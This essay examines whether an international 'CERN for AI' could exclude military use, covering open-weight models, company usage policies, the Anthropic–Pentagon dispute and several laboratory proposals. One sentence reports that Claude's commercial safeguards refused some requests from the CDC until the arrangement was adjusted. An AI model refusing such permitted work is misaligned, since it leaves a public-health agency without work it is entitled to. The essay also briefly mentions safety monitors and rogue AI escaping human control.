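Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta makes available for download, has already been adapted for military purposes. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had turned an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for handling intelligence and advising on operations. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not stop it and could only call it unauthorized. Simmons-Edler and colleagues classify both ChatBIT and Defense Llama, an American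 military version by the company Scale AI, as demonstrated rather than deployed. Because ChatBIT was built on a small and dated model, it is better evidence that a licence does little to prevent military use than that China has gained military power.

Withholding weights works better, but it may not work for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning in June. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets it as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve these abilities for well-meaning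 users.

"Moot" is too strong, because six months is enough time to repair a lot of software. But the short gap means that the conflict between publishing models and excluding military use depends on how good the laboratory's models are. If they were no better than what anyone can already download, publishing them would give armies little they don't already have access to. The conflict becomes serious when the laboratory reaches the frontier, where many people would want a CERN for AI to be.

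A CERN for AI could treat its model weights as CERN treats its accelerator, as an instrument that outsiders may use but not take away, and publish only the research done with them. Some proposals for a CERN for AI include secured weights in the design. Publishing only the research would satisfy the duty to publish "results" if that word means findings. Other laboratories could then read about the model but could not check the findings on it themselves unless they were given access.

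### What has become of companies' rules on use

A laboratory that can't keep military uses out of its model can still forbid them in its terms of use. OpenAI and Google both adopted such restrictions and later loosened them. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a narrower ban on developing weapons or harming people. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

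Google had made that pledge in 2018, after employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit the campaign with slowing the company's return to military work. The Pentagon carried on with Maven, which is now in service. Both companies, like DESY's directors, could change their rules by themselves, which CERN's directors can't do.

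Anthropic tried to keep two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its AI model, Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

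At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

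The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process, and that the designation under one of the laws was illegal. It barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job and that he had stayed within the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

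Anthropic has therefore won against one designation and lost against the other. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The Associated Press reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that the government was expected to contest the August ruling.

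The restrictions at issue were much weaker than CERN's military exclusion, because Anthropic was selling to the armed forces and wanted only two exceptions. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so even these exceptions depended on the customer's promise. Both cases concerned whether the government could punish a supplier for insisting on its terms, not whether the Pentagon had to obey them, and the California court accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere. A company in this position can at least refuse to sell, which would be harder for a CERN for AI because its owners would be the governments asking for the model.

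### What a laboratory could still keep apart

An AI laboratory doesn't have to build general-purpose models. For example, on 15 October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model". They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions, so that one model can reconstruct collisions, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and assess designs for future detectors. Physicists now reconstruct collisions with a chain of specialized programs.

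This applies exclusion by subject to training data instead of machines. A model that has learned only from simulated collisions can't break into a network or plan an air strike, and CERN could probably publish its weights without helping any army. The announcement therefore has little need to address military use, and it doesn't mention it.

The choice of Mistral as a partner is more awkward because in February 2025 the company announced a partnership on defence AI with Helsing, a German company that makes armed drones. CERN has ended talks with research groups because they also worked on military lasers or missiles. Mistral's engineers will presumably learn something about training large scientific models, and they can use it elsewhere.

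A narrow model can also have military uses if its subject does. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in the dead zone, so a model trained only on biological data could still interest a weapons programme. An AI laboratory that wanted CERN's kind of protection would have to choose its sciences as carefully as CERN's founders did, and would give up the general-purpose models that attract most of the money and political interest.

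A laboratory that did build general-purpose models could limit military use in other ways. It could leave material about weapons out of the training data, though this would do little to stop a model from finding software flaws, because a model that has learned to write good code has learned much of what it needs to find them. It could refuse to fine-tune a model (train it further) on military material, such as the dialogues used to train ChatBIT. It could also run the model on its own computers and monitor what users ask.

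The last two limits work only while the laboratory keeps the weights, and monitoring also requires it to control the system on which the model runs. According to the facts in the California case, Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while the version for national security agencies has a monitor that can't intervene and records risk scores Anthropic can't see. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement.

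Exclusion by purpose would still restrict what the laboratory's own staff do, though not what others do with the model afterwards. The staff would not build targeting software, take classified contracts or adapt a model for an army, and an army that wanted those things would have to find its own engineers. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia make a similar case for refusing military money even for basic research, because the money brings researchers and the armed forces closer together and makes it easier for people and knowledge to move between them. A laboratory without classified work can also hire people from many countries and let them talk freely about their work, which was much of what CERN gained from its own exclusion.

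## How proposals for a CERN for AI deal with military use

An AI laboratory may have to give up some open discussion to stay civilian. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes that many countries and companies pool their resources in one project, which would in time lead the world in advanced AI. He wants it to work "for civilian rather than military purposes", but is much less sure how to keep it civilian. Other proposals allow some defence work or choose a narrower subject.

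### A civilian mandate with secured weights

Members of Brundage's project would first design and build highly secure chips and data centres. They would then combine their safety research and agree on how to scale models up. Once that was done, they would pool computing power and methods to take AI well beyond human intelligence. Finally, they would distribute the results around the world, largely as weaker or distilled models (small models trained to imitate a large one). Brundage puts security first because he expects thieves, some of them reckless, to take what the members have just built.

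He wants the model weights to have level 5 protection, the highest on a scale from the think tank RAND. A laboratory at that level could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's best state hackers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he finished in September 2024, Belfield (2025) reported that no company then met even level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders.

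Some of the project's methods would also be secret. Brundage suggests trying segmentation, in which staff on one part of the project don't learn the algorithmic secrets of another, so that a leaker or defector can reveal only a little. He expects the project to absorb ideas from around the world like a "sponge" and release only some of them. Outside scientists could study the models on site or through special interfaces, and the public would learn who can change a model's behaviour and what has gone wrong. But a better way of training a model is a research result, and CERN has to publish its results. Brundage's project would therefore keep the CERN Convention's exclusion of military work but drop much of its requirement to publish.

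The secrecy also brings in intelligence agencies, which a civilian laboratory would most want to keep at a distance. Brundage expects level 5 security to require help from governments, and suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly test the defences. Belfield also thinks that companies may need help from intelligence agencies at the top levels. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a project meant to stay out of military hands could depend on a military agency for its security. Brundage warns of a fine line between useful government help and "capture by the national security state", but he knows of no better way to secure the project.

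He makes the distinction between civilian and military work even finer by suggesting that the project might give intelligence services some of its technology to help them find secret rivals, if it could do so without losing its neutrality. He also wants the United States to lead the project from the beginning. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how an American government might treat a civilian restriction on the world's best model.

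Brundage proposes keeping the models in one place but distributing control over them. High-stakes decisions would need approval from many parties, and people chosen by lot might make some of them. Staff would have strong whistleblower protections. These measures would make it hard to divert a model secretly, but they wouldn't stop a host government willing to do it openly.

Brundage says "I'm not sure" about military use and calls it one of the hardest parts of the plan. Governments might negotiate arms control for less advanced AI in parallel, perhaps using the project's own technology to detect violations. Alternatively, the project might allow defensive military work and share the results widely, so that nobody gains an advantage in attack. The second idea would abandon the exclusion of work with a military purpose, and it depends on a distinction between defence and attack that Claude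 Mythos Preview has already made doubtful for software. Under the last step of the plan, armies could also adapt any weaker models whose weights the project released.

### A European laboratory that would work on defence

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, takes CERN as a model for pooling money and talent and is much readier to include security work. In its 2024 report *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a laboratory costing €30–35 billion over three years. They argue that Europe depends on foreign companies for a technology that will run its power grids, and that hostile states will use AI against Europe. The laboratory would therefore pursue "defensive technology projects", and they recommend learning from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

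Their examples include automated cybersecurity, tools that flag disinformation, and intelligence gathering. CERN could hardly take on intelligence gathering under either version of its Convention if armed forces were the customer. The argument for including it is that Europe needs these tools and no single country has enough talent and computing power to build them. This is a good argument for a European defence project but a weaker one for calling the project a CERN, since CERN earned the trust attached to its name partly by refusing such work.

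Juijn and colleagues divide the laboratory into two security tiers. Most research would be open, at RAND's security levels 1 and 2. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would hold the riskiest models and the sensitive defensive programmes, and governments that wanted its results would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. CERN requires a similar separation at institutes with military groups, but under this proposal the laboratory's own staff would work in both tiers. A defence ministry could probably meet the standards for governments, since they test only the ability to keep information secret.

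The think tank's second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that advances in AI cybersecurity "could be repurposed for offensive capabilities". It proposes giving such work to in-house teams, often in secure facilities and with very little outside collaboration, and most other work to networks of universities and companies.

Publication would depend on how dangerous a model was. The laboratory would start by releasing weights openly. It would license the weights of riskier models to qualified firms and keep the most dangerous models on its own computers, where customers could use them but not copy them. This is a sensible way to reconcile publishing weights with keeping them from armies. Its weak point is the licensed models, because a firm that holds the weights could sell to a defence ministry unless its contract forbade it, and the laboratory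 would have to detect any breach.

Petropoulos and colleagues would invite Britain, Switzerland and Canada to join EU countries as founders. Full members could use the upper tier, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. Companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments could lose access. These rules grant access based on political alignment, whereas CERN's military exclusion let it host people from opposing sides. Switzerland, which insisted on a civilian mandate for CERN, might question the upper tier.

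Political representatives of the member countries would appoint the director and approve major releases, with votes partly weighted by each country's investment. At CERN, each member has one vote. A few large funders that wanted a model for their armed forces would therefore find it easier to get their way in the AI laboratory than at CERN.

### A narrower subject

CERN's founders avoided much of the dual-use problem by choosing their subject carefully, and some proponents of a CERN for AI would do the same. An essay from Chatham House, the London think tank, describes a version that would research AI safety without necessarily building its own systems. It could produce robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases, all of which private companies may undersupply. Companies would give its researchers controlled access to their best models.

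An army would gain less from such a laboratory than from one that trained frontier models, but safety research still has military value. Commanders want models that follow instructions and don't fail in unfamiliar conditions, and a method that makes a medical model more reliable may do the same for a targeting model. Testers who check whether a model can break into a network have to get it to try, and their notes on how they got it to succeed would interest an attacker. Chatham House reports a related worry that testers might need copies of companies' models, which would help those models spread.

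Safety research varies in its military value. A dataset for measuring bias in hiring tools is of very little use to an army. According to Chatham House, studying how a model works internally may not require the latest systems. A laboratory could therefore do much of this research on models that armies already have. A laboratory that did only these kinds of research could publish nearly everything, but it would depend on companies for access to the most advanced models and might struggle to hire researchers who wanted to work on them.

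In 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control or that people deliberately use to harm others. Spreading the work over several laboratories limits the damage if one of them fails or is captured. But the defenders would probably need models about as capable as the ones they were defending against, so the dual-use problem would remain.

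A laboratory could also narrow its subject to public-good applications. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest models for designing battery materials, a privacy-protected health dataset and systems for managing renewable power grids. An air force has little use for a model trained to balance a power grid, although an enemy planning to attack the grid might use one. The Centre for Future Generations regards these applications as additions to general-purpose AI. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, it argues that Europe's preference for separate tools for each sector has left it vulnerable, because general models increasingly outperform specialized ones. Limiting a laboratory to subjects with little military use would make it easier to keep civilian but also less important.

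### Whether governments would share it

Rabi objected to a shared reactor because each government would put its own interests first, and the same objection applies to frontier AI. Chatham House points out that most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which are arguably in a technological arms race, and that founding an international body may be harder now than just after the Second World War.

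Brundage accepts that his plan is a lot like the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and that it might fail in the same way. He sees two differences. Private companies developed AI, so it did not begin as a government weapon. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated, with a single Dutch company, ASML, making one of the essential machines. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

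Governments that control chips can use them to reward members and can deny them to outsiders. That may give a country a reason to join, but not to stop using AI for defence once it has joined. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies, starting with a pilot and leaving agreements with adversaries until last. He argues that it would be more peaceful and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. Allies already share weapons, so a project among them is easier to imagine than one that includes China. But they also have the least reason to renounce military use, since part of the attraction would be a shared advantage over their rivals.

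Other proposals use arrangements not modelled on CERN to get governments to join. In a 2023 paper, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The ban would stop armies from buying the same capability from a company. It would also require every major power to give up its own frontier projects, and the paper leaves aside whether that is politically feasible.

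Researchers at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefer Intelsat as a model. The United States and its partners founded this satellite consortium in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, so the United States could share the system while keeping the largest say. Intelsat's 1971 agreement ruled out specialized services for military purposes but did not restrict military use of ordinary public telecommunications, so armed forces could make calls over the same satellites as everyone else. An AI laboratory could similarly refuse to build anything for an army while selling it the standard model, but the army would then still get the valuable part of general-purpose AI.

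### Giving someone the power to refuse

If governments won't promise to forgo military use, a laboratory might let another body block it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities, funders and other research bodies create vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research. The proposal addresses a gap in the CERN Convention, which does not provide for an inspector, although the paper is not about a CERN for AI.

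A committee could use the veto only for defined reasons, such as credible evidence that an armed force would integrate the work into its systems, or a breach of international law. The proposal would also allow appeals and protect those who refuse against retaliation. Sahoo and colleagues want communities that have suffered from military AI or surveillance to hold binding votes. Institutions could do all this by changing contracts and grant conditions, without a new treaty.

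They argue that ethics reviews fail because responsibility is spread over too many people, and support this with a toy model. If *n* organizations handle a piece of research, and *α* is the probability that each additional one co-ordinates with the rest, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is *α*^(*n*−1)/*n*. Their default values of six organizations and *α* = 0.95 give about 13 per cent. A veto raises the share to 100 per cent only because they set it at that value, so the model illustrates their argument but does not test it.

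The veto is meant to leave inquiry and publication alone, but it can't prevent anyone from using a model once a laboratory has published the weights. The proposal would therefore suit a laboratory that kept its weights private and decided on each customer separately. The laboratory's member governments would also have to accept a committee that could refuse their own defence ministries. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the milder suggestion that review boards like those for biosafety assess the civil-military implications of AI projects. Governments would probably find that easier to accept.

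### The rules a European laboratory would meet

A European laboratory would start under an existing civilian-only rule. The 2021 regulation for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, required the research it funds to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". Like CERN's rule, this excludes research based on its purpose.

The European Commission has been loosening its commitment to that rule. In a January 2024 white paper on dual-use research, it offered three options: improving the existing arrangements, dropping the exclusive civil focus in parts of the next programme, or creating a separate fund for dual-use work. In its March 2025 white paper on European defence, the Commission said that the European Innovation Council, a part of Horizon Europe, would invest in dual-use technologies, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*. That July, it proposed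 a successor to Horizon Europe, starting in 2028, that would also allow dual-use innovation.

The laboratory's legal form would also make a civilian-only rule easier to change. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU sets up by regulation for research with industry, because a treaty like CERN's would take too long. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. But the Council of the EU can amend such a regulation by qualified majority, so a single country could not block the removal of a military exclusion the way any CERN member can.

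Much of the computing power may come from AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen likened to a CERN for AI in February 2025. Public and private investors would fund them jointly, and the Centre for Future Generations expects the EU to control only a share of the computing time proportional to its funding. Limiting that share to civilian work would not stop the other owners from selling time to an arms company. The think tank hopes that RAISE, the Commission's planned research council for AI in science, will use much of the public share and become the research hub of a CERN for AI, with restricted access to dual-use work.

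The debate at DESY suggests what a European laboratory might face if it later reconsidered a civil clause. Alexander Glazov, a physicist there, argues in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* that military research would put off foreign partners, who have paid for much of the equipment in his field. Russia paid about 27 per cent of the cost of building the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. Glazov also warns that military work could make the laboratory, which is in the middle of a large city, a legitimate target in a war. An AI data centre could become a legitimate target for the same reason, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to agree on when civilian AI infrastructure becomes a military objective.

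DESY was still debating its clause when the collection appeared in May 2025. By then German politics had moved against civil clauses. A 2024 Bavarian law pushes universities to co-operate with the army and rules out such clauses. The new federal government's coalition agreement promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and named AI among the technologies the government wanted for the armed forces. A joint committee of two national science bodies had also said that some civil clauses might violate the constitutional freedom of research.

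A treaty would protect a civilian mandate better than a laboratory's own principles, but only if its wording were tight enough. The European Space Agency's 1975 convention commits it to co-operation "for exclusively peaceful purposes", which sounds at least as strict as CERN's Article II, but the agency has long read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", which allows it to work on defence systems. In November 2025 its member states backed European Resilience from Space, a programme for security and defence users as well as civilian ones, without having to amend the convention. CERN's members would find that much harder because Article II excludes work for military requirements, which would cover an army's order for a satellite to watch for attacks, even though such a satellite may be peaceful.
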